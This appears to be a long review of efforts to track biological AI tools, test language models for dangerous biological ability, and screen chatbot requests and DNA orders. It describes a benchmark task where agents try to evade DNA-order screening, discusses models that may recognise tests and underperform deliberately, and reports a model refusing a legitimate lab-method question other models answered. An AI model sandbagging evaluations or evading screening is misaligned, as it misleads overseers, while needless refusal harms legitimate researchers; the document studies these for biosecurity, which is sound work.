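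The 13 Red tools make up 23% of the 57 individually rated, but the share among all 1,131 tools is probably lower because the team chose the 57 from the most capable. The team also wanted variety in tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse, so it could have left out a worrying tool because a similar one was already chosen. The other 310 tools on the shortlist have no individual rating, and some may deserve a Red.

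Experts and targeted searches supplied 241 of the 1,131 tools, or 21%. The literature search either missed these or did not cover the places where they appeared. A fully automatic successor would need another way to find them.

### How the score works

Each tool's composite score is based on how much it could contribute to a harmful project (misuse-relevant capability), how well developed and dependable it is (maturity), and how easily an outsider can get and run it (availability). A powerful method that exists only as a description in a paper would score high on capability but low on maturity and availability.

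Zakaria lists these components without their weights, but an invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose that experts rate two tools from 1 to 5:

| | Capability | Maturity | Availability | Equal weights | Capability counts 60%, the others 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, a powerful research prototype | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Tool B, a polished free website | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

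Tool B is the greater concern under equal weights, but giving capability more weight puts Tool A first. If the threshold for Red were 3.5, the choice of weights would determine which tool was rated Red.

The right weighting of capability and availability depends on who might misuse the tool, so no measurement can settle it. Capability should count for more if the main worry is states, since a skilled laboratory could get a difficult prototype to work, and availability should count for more if it is amateurs. A single score has to assume some mixture of these threats, and a reader who sees only the colour rating can't tell which mixture was assumed.

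### The planned observatory

The index describes the field at one moment. RAND calls existing assessments of this kind "mostly static and descriptive" and is developing the Risk Index Observatory to keep the ratings up to date. The plan has five main steps:

1. Automated web searches find new tools almost as soon as they appear.
2. A language model specialised in the field reads their technical descriptions.
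3. The software makes a preliminary estimate of risk and puts the tools in order of priority.
4. Experts assess the tools for capability, accessibility and potential for misuse.
5. Governments and developers receive warnings, trends and advice.

A public website is to show summaries, with fuller results for trusted government users. RAND also plans a calculator for developers, who would enter a model's characteristics and their release plans and receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not certify that a model is safe. The estimate would also depend on developers knowing what their model can do, and many have never checked. Epoch AI found that only 2.3% of the models in its database came with a report of any risk-related test before release.

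Little of this existed in late August 2026:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Ratings of 57 tools in the Global Risk Index | Complete |
| Observatory platform | In development |
| Public website and restricted dashboards | Planned |
| Automated web search | Planned, with no date beyond "eventually" |
| Language model for reading and sorting | Planned |
| Calculator for developers | Planned |

RAND's description of the project gives no accuracy figures for the sorting step, which is unsurprising for software still in planning. Testing its accuracy will be difficult because the obvious set of tools to test it on, the 57 that experts have already assessed, includes only 13 rated Red. A model that recognises 80% of Red tools would find all 13 about one time in eighteen, so even a perfect result would leave considerable doubt about the model's accuracy. If RAND used some of the 57 to train the model,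 fewer would remain for testing.

RAND wants to automate the early steps because of the workload. Epoch AI's 1,196 models span about 17 months, or roughly 70 a month. Assessing every new model as thoroughly as the index's team did would take more work each month than that team did in total. Most new tools will therefore get only an automated assessment, and experts will look only at those ranked high enough.

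### A working version of the first steps

Epoch AI has already built something close to the first two steps of RAND's plan, though its system collects facts about models and does not rate their danger. Its researchers searched two large databases of scientific papers and a chemistry preprint server, and found about 34,000 candidate papers. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each title and abstract and labeled the paper "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" for whether it described a relevant new model. The researchers kept the "Maybe" papers because missing a relevant paper would be worse than reading an extra one. A language model then checked the full texts.

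Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash then filled in a form for each model in the remaining papers, recording its category, size, training data, availability and safeguards. Gemini had to support its entries with exact quotations from the paper. This is a sensible defence against invented facts, since a person or a simple program can check whether a quotation is there.

The model must also distinguish what authors did about safety from what they only said. It must not count a statement that a tool's benefits outweigh its risks as a risk assessment. Removing dangerous viruses from the training data counts as a safeguard if the authors did it for safety.

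People fully reviewed only the 72 of 1,196 entries that Epoch AI considered most notable. They also checked every entry that reported a safeguard, which could correct false reports but not find safeguards the software had overlooked. The share of all models with safeguards, reported as 3.2%, could therefore be somewhat too low, but the software would have to have missed a great many for safeguards to be common.

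The openness figures may be too low for a similar reason. Epoch AI reports that 58% of models have public code for running them and 23% have public weights, the numbers a model learns during training. The software recorded weights as public only if the paper stated it, but some developers release weights later or mention them only on the page that hosts their code.

*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, described an earlier version of the database with just over 360 models. The increase to 1,196 is a poor measure of the field's growth, because the newer count covers a different period and more types of model. Villalobos and Atanasov found a marked slowdown in biological model development after 2021, whereas Zakaria reports rapid growth in all eight categories of the index. Both can be true, since the number of tools can grow quickly while the largest ones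 stop getting much larger.

The database and the index are also not fully independent. Epoch AI adapted the database's categories from the index, and collaborators at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience supplied the first version of its search terms. If both projects miss a type of tool, it may be because they used the same search terms.

### What interviews add

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a US non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. Its staff interviewed experts for the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), which summarises developments up to the beginning of April 2026 in a few pages of prose, without scores.

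The experts interviewed made judgements that would be hard to extract from papers. They saw the period as one of steady refinement, while a tracker that relied on the developers' description of RFdiffusion3 might treat it as a major advance. RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool from the University of Washington, is about ten times as fast as its predecessor and combines functions that used to require separate models. The scan also reports that large biological models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses.

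NTI also observes that AI agents that write and run code have made existing biological software easier to use, which matters for any availability score. Someone who could not have installed a complicated research program in 2024 may now be able to ask an agent to do it. The program has become more available without any action by its developers, and a tracker that watches only for new releases would not detect the change.

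Interviews also have weaknesses. A few experts cannot know a thousand tools, and readers cannot easily check whether other experts would have given the same answers. Without scores, one scan is also hard to compare with the next. Interviews work best for identifying what has changed and why it matters, but someone still has to find and test the individual tools afterward.

| Project | Main material | Who makes the judgement | Result |
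|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Index | Papers and experts' suggestions | Expert assessors | Ratings for 57 tools |
| Epoch AI's database | Papers | Language models, with people checking some entries | Facts about 1,196 models |
| NTI's horizon scan | Interviews and recent news | Experts and NTI staff | Prose summary |
| Risk Index Observatory (planned) | Web searches and technical descriptions | A language model first, then experts | Ratings, trends and warnings |

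### How assessments age

In 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that no available AI tool could design a new virus from scratch. Zakaria's January 2026 presentation listed the Evo bacteriophages as a recent leap in capability. The forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) reports that 16 of the 285 synthesised Evo designs produced working viruses, and that several differed enough from known viruses to plausibly count as new species.

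The National Academies described the tools of their time, so a later experiment does not show that they were wrong. The new viruses infect only bacteria, as RAND's 2026 podcast episode *Biosecurity in the AI Era* also points out, and nearly 95% of the designs failed. But an official who still relied on the 2025 conclusion a year later would have believed that AI could not design any working virus, which was no longer true.

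The observatory would need to search for new results from existing tools and then reassess those tools' ratings. Rating each tool only once, on its release, would not have solved this problem, because Evo and Evo 2 already existed when researchers produced the new results with them.

About one in five models in Epoch AI's database is an adapted version of an earlier one, and 58 models build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. If someone discovered a dangerous use for ESM-2, the database could be used to find which other models to check. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes an online file of the database that updates every day, though this does not mean that anyone has reconsidered the older entries.

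Lists of leading tools go out of date quickly as well. Most of the 57 tools in the index had appeared in the 18 months before the research. NTI had to extend its spring scan almost immediately because Anthropic and OpenAI released more capable language models later in April. Automation would help most with this problem, since software can repeat a search every night at little cost.

### What an automated tracker would miss

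The observatory's language model is meant to read technical descriptions, which developers usually write to show how well a tool performs its intended task. Developers may exaggerate the tool's abilities or never consider its harmful uses. Even an accurate description may not show what the tool enables people to do. Aharony notes that a catalogue can record a model's existence, size, openness and reported safeguards and still lack this information. Size is a particularly poor guide to what a model can do, because larger biological models do not consistently outperform smaller ones.

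Direct tests give better evidence. Aharony cites a model trained only on sequences collected before 2020. It predicted 66% of the common mutations that later appeared in the part of the COVID-19 virus that attaches to human cells. Nobody could have worked out that number from the model's design. Zakaria recommends urgently testing the highest-priority tools, including by deliberately trying to misuse them. Such tests are already common for general language models, but Aharony finds much less published testing of biological models and suspects there is little secret work either, because few people have the skills.

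An entry that correctly records a safeguard can also mislead. Developers can exclude dangerous viruses from a model's training data, but further training can undo the effect, as it partly did with Evo 2. Epoch AI therefore warns against treating a recorded safeguard as evidence that nobody can use the model for harm. Automatically subtracting points from a model's risk score for every safeguard would repeat this mistake.

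Some tools never appear in the material a tracker collects. NTI names Isomorphic Labs and Nabla as companies that do not give outsiders access to their latest models. It suggests this may prevent some misuse but also makes the models' abilities harder to see. Epoch AI has little insight into what drug companies develop for themselves. It also left out about 165 papers that had passed the first check, because they would have had to be bought individually. Its published search terms are all in English, although the index found tools from 76 countries.

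Like the word search for preprints, Epoch AI's search can miss published work that uses other terms. Its query for software that predicts the properties of pathogens looks for phrases such as "zoonotic spillover" and "host tropism". Manlangit and colleagues found that ProteinMPNN, a widely used protein design program, was missing from Epoch AI's data, though this may be simply because it came out before September 2024. They also found that ESM-2 and ESM-3 were absent from the protein category because Epoch AI files them as general-purpose models. A user who filters the database for protein tools would therefore miss some of the most influential ones.

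Combinations of tools are even harder to track. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes agents that plan, remember earlier steps, use outside software and carry out complex tasks on their own. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology released in April 2026, has an add-on that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to NTI. An agent could use one program to generate a thousand designs and another to discard those unlikely to work. The second program might look harmless by itself, but it would save much of the expensive laboratory work of testing designs that fail.

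The index rates tools one at a time, not in combination. Its 57 tools form 1,596 possible pairs, and Epoch AI's 1,196 models form more than 700,000. Most pairs would be useless, but someone has to identify the useful ones. Zakaria warns that fixed categories miss risks at the boundaries between them and that connecting tools to general-purpose AI could make misuse easier. Epoch AI records which models an agent uses, so a tracker could start with combinations that researchers have already built.

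Automation would also carry over the index's subjective choices. If the observatory keeps the same components and weights, its software will apply one team's view of the threat to every new tool. This would be more consistent than relying on a changing group of experts, making trends easier to follow. But if the weights undervalue, say, prototypes that only skilled laboratories can use, the software will repeatedly place such tools near the bottom of the queue, where the experts who might notice the mistake would seldom see them. RAND could reduce this risk by recalculating the rankings with several sets of weights and sending experts any tool that ranks near the top in at least one. Experts could also assess a random sample of low-ranked tools, which would give the first real estimate of how many the software misses.

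## Testing language models for dangerous biological ability

Few developers of biological AI tools test them for misuse, but the companies behind the leading language models now routinely test theirs. They release models too often for experts to mark every answer by hand, so many of the tests run automatically. The table lists the three main types, from least to most realistic.

| Test | What the model produces | What marks it | What a high score leaves open |
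|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | A choice from a list | A program with an answer key | Whether the model can plan an experiment |
| Written answers | A laboratory protocol | Another language model with a rubric | Whether the protocol would work |
| Computer tasks | Working code or a DNA design | A program that checks the output | Whether a person could do the laboratory work |

All three measure what a model can do by itself, not uplift, which also depends on how people use the model's answers.

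### Multiple-choice questions

LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology tests, includes questions about faulty laboratory protocols. To write them, researchers altered or removed steps in published protocols and described what would go wrong. The model has to choose the right correction from a list. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which describes risk tests on a coding model from Meta, used 82 of these questions.

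A program can mark thousands of such answers in seconds, and every model gets the same questions. But models can guess. With four options, guessing every answer scores 25% on average, and a model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest averages 70% (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25). Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than producing it without one. And the original protocol may have been in the model's training data, in which case the model only has to detect the change. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, reduces this last problem by including some unpublished protocols.

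The best-known question test in biosecurity, the Virology Capabilities Test from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about why experiments fail and how to fix them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), about three dozen leading experts who took parts of the test averaged 22%, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

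Novices who took the test with the help of language models averaged 28%. They may have used older models than those that scored 55% or more, which would explain part of the gap. But a novice can also ask the wrong question or reject a correct answer, so a model's own score is a poor estimate of how well a novice would do with its help.

Tests of this kind lose their value once most models pass them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In the method's simplest version,

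probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 4. On questions of difficulty 0, they answer correctly 95% and 98% of the time, so telling them apart would take hundreds of questions. On questions of difficulty 3.5, they answer correctly 38% and 62% of the time, so a few dozen questions would usually be enough.

Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer give useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers also expect to matter most for real-world risk. Such gains can be hard to see in an overall average. If a test has 80 easy questions that every model answers correctly and 20 hard ones, improving from 20% to 60% on the hard ones raises a model's overall score only from 84% to 92%.

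### Written protocols and RAND's automated grader

Asking a model to write out a procedure tests something closer to what a user would want from it. The answers are also harder to mark, because two good protocols can differ in wording, quantities and even methods. Experts can allow for these differences, but their time is expensive.

*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a June 2025 RAND report by Persaud, Lee and colleagues, describes an evaluation graded by a language model. The models under test wrote step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques that someone might use to make a harmless stand-in for a biological threat. The grader scored each answer against a rubric of what the instructions had to contain.

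A school experiment shows how this kind of marking works. Students can extract DNA from strawberries by mashing the fruit, mixing it with salt and washing-up liquid to break open the cells, filtering out the pulp, and pouring cold alcohol onto the filtered liquid. The DNA then appears as white threads. Suppose a model gives these instructions: "Mash the strawberries. Stir in salt and washing-up liquid. Add cold alcohol. Pour everything through a coffee filter and keep the liquid."

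| Required element | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mash the fruit | 1 | 1 |
| Add salt and detergent | 2 | 2 |
| Filter out the pulp | 1 | 1 |
| Add cold alcohol | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

The answer gets full marks, but the experiment would fail. The alcohol makes the DNA clump before the filtering, so the filter catches the DNA along with the pulp and the student keeps the wrong part. The grader applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric required only that each step be present, in any order. Persaud and colleagues list the order of steps among the rubric design problems they still need to solve.

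GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest of the 11 models tested. Both are now several generations old, so the ranking is only of historical interest. Scores rose with the models' general reasoning ability. Better reasoning may well produce better protocols, but a grader that rewards clear, confident writing could create the same pattern.

The more lasting result is that the grader matched human experts at applying the rubrics in preliminary checks. Persaud and colleagues conclude that automated testing for dangerous capabilities may be feasible, but they call for a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy before anyone draws firm conclusions.

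Such a study would have to compare the experts with each other as well as with the grader. Suppose two experts independently mark 100 rubric items and agree on 85. A grader that agrees with each of them on about 85 does about as well as a third expert might. If the experts agreed on 97, the same grader would be clearly worse than they are. The study would also need both weak and strong answers, because a grader can be much better at marking one kind than the other.

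### How grading errors distort scores

Suppose a grader gives credit for 95% of the elements that are present in an answer, but also for 20% of those that are missing, perhaps because it accepts "use a suitable temperature" where the rubric requires an actual temperature. The measured score is then

measured score = 0.95 × true score + 0.20 × (1 − true score)

The grader correctly gives 80% to a model with a true score of 80%, but it gives 42.5% to a model with a true score of 30%. This shrinks the gap between them from 50 points to 37.5, and the weaker model may cross a threshold that it should not have reached. The grader would agree with experts on 92% of items for the stronger model but only 84.5% for the weaker one, so testing the grader mainly on good answers would make it look more accurate than it is.

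Reversing the formula would recover the true score if the two error rates were known and constant, but they may change from one model to another. A grader could mark long answers more leniently, or answers that resemble its own writing, and a correction based on one model's answers would then be wrong for another's.

Graders also differ in strictness, as the two models in the bioRxiv study did. A developer who changes graders between releases could mistake this difference for a change in the model being tested.

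In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a later RAND study, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) treat expert marking as the gold standard for open-ended tasks and look for cheaper ways to approximate it. As the title indicates, they favour simple designs. Simple graders also have a practical advantage in biosecurity, because an expert who doubts a score can more easily find out how it was produced.

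A more basic problem is partial credit, because a protocol with nine correct steps and one fatal mistake can score 90%. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of the laboratory-software company Benchling, contains 149 cases in which scientists had modified a published protocol for a real experiment. Models had to make a suitable modification themselves and were scored against a rubric. Claude Opus 5 came first with 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

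*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) reports how often a model produces a complete protocol that passes for molecular cloning, the routine work of joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system tested, passed 27.0% of the time on developing protocols. Many failures were near misses, in which the plan contained an error that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check. Few came from a lack of basic knowledge. A near miss would earn many points under most rubrics but still fail in the lab. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

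GPT-6 Astra did considerably better with repeated attempts, solving 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once in ten attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same 27% chance of success, it would have solved about 48 (1 − 0.73^10 is 96%). Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and it failed at others almost every time. A user would also have to know which of the ten protocols works. An expert might know, but a novice would have to try them in the laboratory.

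### Tasks that a program can check

Software can check some outputs without a rubric. If a model designs DNA fragments, a program can simulate joining them and check whether they form the intended sequence. *LABBench2* checks cloning designs this way. Models write their plans in a simple structured language, and a program tests each component and then the whole procedure.

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, apply the method to biosecurity. They argue that such tests should preferably rely on programs that check the output, because human and model markers are more subjective. Their benchmark tests AI agents that can run code and, for some tasks, search the web. It has three tasks:

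- **Fragment design.** The agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join into a longer sequence.
- **Screening evasion.** The agent tries to get around the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders. The researchers withheld the prompt to avoid helping anyone do this.
- **Laboratory robot.** The agent writes code that makes a low-cost robot mix the right liquids in the right order to join pieces of DNA.

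The researchers ran each of eight models ten times on each task. Programs scored the answers, giving partial credit for each criterion met. For comparison, biologists spent a total of 175 hours on the same tasks. They had a doctorate or similar experience, and at least two years of programming experience. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI.

| | Fragment design | Screening evasion | Laboratory robot |
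|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (average) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | Refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | Refused all | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

The table shows five of the eight models. Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For screening evasion, this can be true of only four models, because three others refused every attempt and one refused more than 90% of attempts. The models were weakest on this task, which has no published method to follow.

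The comparison with experts is also less impressive than it appears. For fragment design, the published average, margin of error and percentile rankings imply that one of the 12 experts scored full marks, four scored about 0.75 and the other seven scored about zero. A model could therefore beat the median expert by getting almost anything right.

The experts may have scored low partly because they had to write programs to design the fragments, whereas a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. Several experts made coding errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future studies let experts use their usual tools. The results are good evidence that agents can write correct biological software, but weaker evidence that they know more biology than the experts.

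The researchers also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using a standard kit and harmless DNA. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote the code from the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot. A person loaded the code, passed any error messages back to the model, and ran the corrected code unchanged. All three experiments produced the right DNA. The model did better than in the simulated test, probably because it had not always checked its own work there. An automated test can therefore underestimate what a model will do for a user who reports errors back to it.

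But a robot that mixes liquids performs only one step in a longer process, and Liu and colleagues say that agents can complete most of their tasks by writing code. Agents may perform worse when they have to decide for themselves which step comes next. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that they could begin to use biological AI tools, which might lower the expertise a user needs. According to *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026), a summary of recent research, many agents chose the right tool about 80% of the time when asked directly, but all did worse when the same question was part of a realistic workflow. They failed mostly because they mishandled data or a step they had to carry out alone, and giving them more biological detail did not reliably help.

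### The randomised laboratory trial

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people access to language models, withhold it from others, and compare what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, in the largest such trial in a physical laboratory.

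The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some requests. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

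The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

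The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The difference in the second row falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference in the third row meets it (P = 0.025), but that row leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The group with language models also grew cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

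Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with a language model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The data are therefore consistent with a slight harm, no effect or a substantial benefit, though the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the completion rates, it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

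### What the transcripts revealed

A team from SecureBio and RAND later examined participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with Jon Sanders, 2026) focuses on the DNA assembly task. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. Both choices can be made on a computer, so a language model should be able to help.

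| Participants with access to language models | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 |

The original trial counted 56 of the 60 people as requesting the correct materials, but many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The count therefore made it look as if most people knew what to do and then failed at the bench. A rubric that only checks whether the right item appears somewhere in an answer could overstate knowledge in the same way.

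Of the 29 people who started with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. This rate probably overstates how well the rest would have done with better advice, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the models gave incorrect advice often enough that a lack of practical skill cannot fully explain the results. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

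### Two readings of the trial

One interpretation is that the computer tests overstate risk. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

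In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on skills learned through practice, Olvera puts more weight on this last point. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, in which beginners learn by watching someone experienced and by failing repeatedly. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately depends on the angle of the pipette, the thickness of the liquid and the speed of the hand. If such skills are the main obstacle, a model's knowledge of virology matters less.

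*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier research. Like OpenAI's GPT-4 study, a RAND exercise with 45 participants found no statistically significant benefit from language models over the internet alone. The MIT researchers warned of widespread access, but their classroom exercise had no internet-only group for comparison. The paper adds that an attack requires materials, equipment, practical work and a way to release the agent, as well as information. Its judgement that current models posed no immediate risk rests on evidence from the GPT-4 generation, which developers have since replaced.

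The opposing interpretation is that the trial tested models too early and with too few people to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. The observed rate was much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

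The cell-growing task also weakens the argument that misuse is difficult without practical skill. Biologists expected the task to be hard without a teacher, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The participants did have one advantage over an attacker, because they had an equipped laboratory and could take materials from an inventory.

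Both interpretations can be true. In 2025, question tests exaggerated what a novice could achieve with a model, and the transcripts suggest that bad advice was one reason. Better models would remove part of that obstacle, but they would not improve a novice's manual skills. How much of the obstacle remains is uncertain, even for work on a computer. Agents score highly on the fragment tasks in ABC-Bench, but the best system in *BenchBench-Cloning* still fails to produce a workable protocol in nearly three attempts out of four. The trial's estimate of 1.42 therefore applies to mid-2025 models, and it would be a mistake to use it as an upper limit for current ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

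### How developers turn results into decisions

Before releasing a model, developers have to decide whether its biological abilities warrant stronger safeguards. Automated tests provide only some of the information they need.

| Question | Main source of the answer |
|---|---|
| Who might misuse the model, and how? | Expert judgement |
| How well does it perform on related tasks? | Automated tests |
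| Do those tests cover the steps that matter? | Expert judgement |
| How much would it help a real person? | Trials with people, and expert judgement where no current trial exists |
| Is that enough to require stronger safeguards? | The company's own decision |

A model that fails basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide someone through a difficult procedure, provided the test measured its full ability. A high score removes one reason to think a model is safe, but does not prove that it is dangerous. In 2025, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Results from tests such as SecureBio's virology questions influenced these decisions.

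Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 follows the same logic. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the blog bede.im, quotes a notice telling users that the model "is more capable and has stronger safeguards as a result". Tests can support the claim that the model is more capable, but deciding that it therefore needs stronger safeguards requires judgements about which abilities matter, how strict the safeguards should be, and how much inconvenience to legitimate users is acceptable.

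That inconvenience can be considerable. The blog's author and a colleague asked several models about a method for removing human DNA from patient samples so that microbes are easier to detect. Opus 5.5 refused, while its predecessor, Opus 5, and four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered. The colleague, an expert in the method, graded the best answers, from two of the open-weight models, at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. This was only one question, graded by one person. Still, if other models already provide the same help, withholding it may reduce the overall risk very little, and testing a single model cannot show whether they do.

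Some developers address this by comparing their model with those already available. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that Meta's model performed at or below the level of other open models on tests of virology and dangerous pathogens, and about as well as human experts. The first comparison suggests that releasing the model adds little risk, while the second suggests that the risk from all such models may already be significant. The developer has to decide which comparison matters. If every developer used only the first, each release could look harmless while the abilities available to everyone kept rising.

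Test results can also help developers choose safeguards. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers restrict help with screening evasion for all users, but provide different levels of access to help with fragment design and laboratory robots, because many legitimate researchers need that help. The programs that marked the three tasks could not have made this distinction because it depends on who uses each ability and why.

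### Models that recognise a test

A test score is a good guide to a model's ability only if the model performs as well as it can, and to its behaviour only if it would act the same way with real users. A model that recognises a test might give weaker answers than it could, which would hide a dangerous ability, or refuse requests more readily than usual, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

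ABC-Bench shows that a test's purpose is hard to hide. The researchers worded the screening-evasion prompt to conceal its harmful aim, but the newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI noticed it and refused, so the researchers could not measure how well those models could do the task. The refusals don't show that the models knew they were being tested, since they might have refused a real user for the same reason. The researchers also excluded refused attempts from the scores, so Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on fragment design comes from fewer than half of its attempts.

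Refusals are easy to count, but a deliberately poor answer can look exactly like a failure from lack of ability, and an automated grader would give both the same low score. Developers can test versions of a model without its usual safeguards, or compare its answers to the same problem in obvious and disguised forms. A large difference would be a warning that the model may be underperforming deliberately, but a small one would be less informative, because the model might have recognised the problem in both.

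## Screening requests to chatbots and orders for DNA

Software checks what people ask publicly available language models and what the models are about to answer. Many DNA companies screen their orders in a similar way. These are the automated biosecurity checks already in routine use. They screen real people, some of whom try to get around them, so they are the best evidence of how monitors work outside a laboratory.

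### How a request classifier works

A request classifier is a program that estimates how likely a message is to fall into a forbidden category, such as requests for help making a virus more contagious, and flags the message if the estimate is above a threshold. The simplest classifiers look for listed words. Others are language models trained on examples of harmful and harmless requests, and they can read a whole conversation. Earlier messages may show, for example, whether a question about how long a virus survives in air came from a ventilation engineer.

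*A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) describes a research prototype that checks each exchange twice, once before the request reaches the model and once before the answer reaches the user. The second check can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless. Each check uses up to five tests: listed words, near-matches to those words, similarity of meaning, long strings of DNA or protein letters, and matches with a database of pathogen sequences. One positive test blocks the exchange.

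The first response to a flag is usually an automatic refusal. A developer can also have a slower, more capable model check what a lightweight classifier flags. Human reviewers come in later and look at the account more than the single message. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigators who work out what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts involved and use the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Some cases start with a partner's tip or public information rather than a classifier flag.

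Meng and Zhang tested their prototype on 30 harmful and 30 safe requests, using three word lists of increasing length:

| Word list | Harmful requests blocked (recall) | Safe requests blocked (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 13 of 30 (43%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Medium, chosen by people | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| Long, combining all terms | 22 of 30 (73%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

The authors consider the medium list the best balance. Replacing it with the long one would catch four more harmful requests but block eleven more safe ones. With only 30 harmful requests, the medium list's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. The figures mostly describe word matching, because the prototype's tests for meaning and for pathogen sequences were off by default when it checked requests. The long list is imprecise on any biological text. When the authors used it to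 clean a collection of coronavirus papers, it removed 70% of them.

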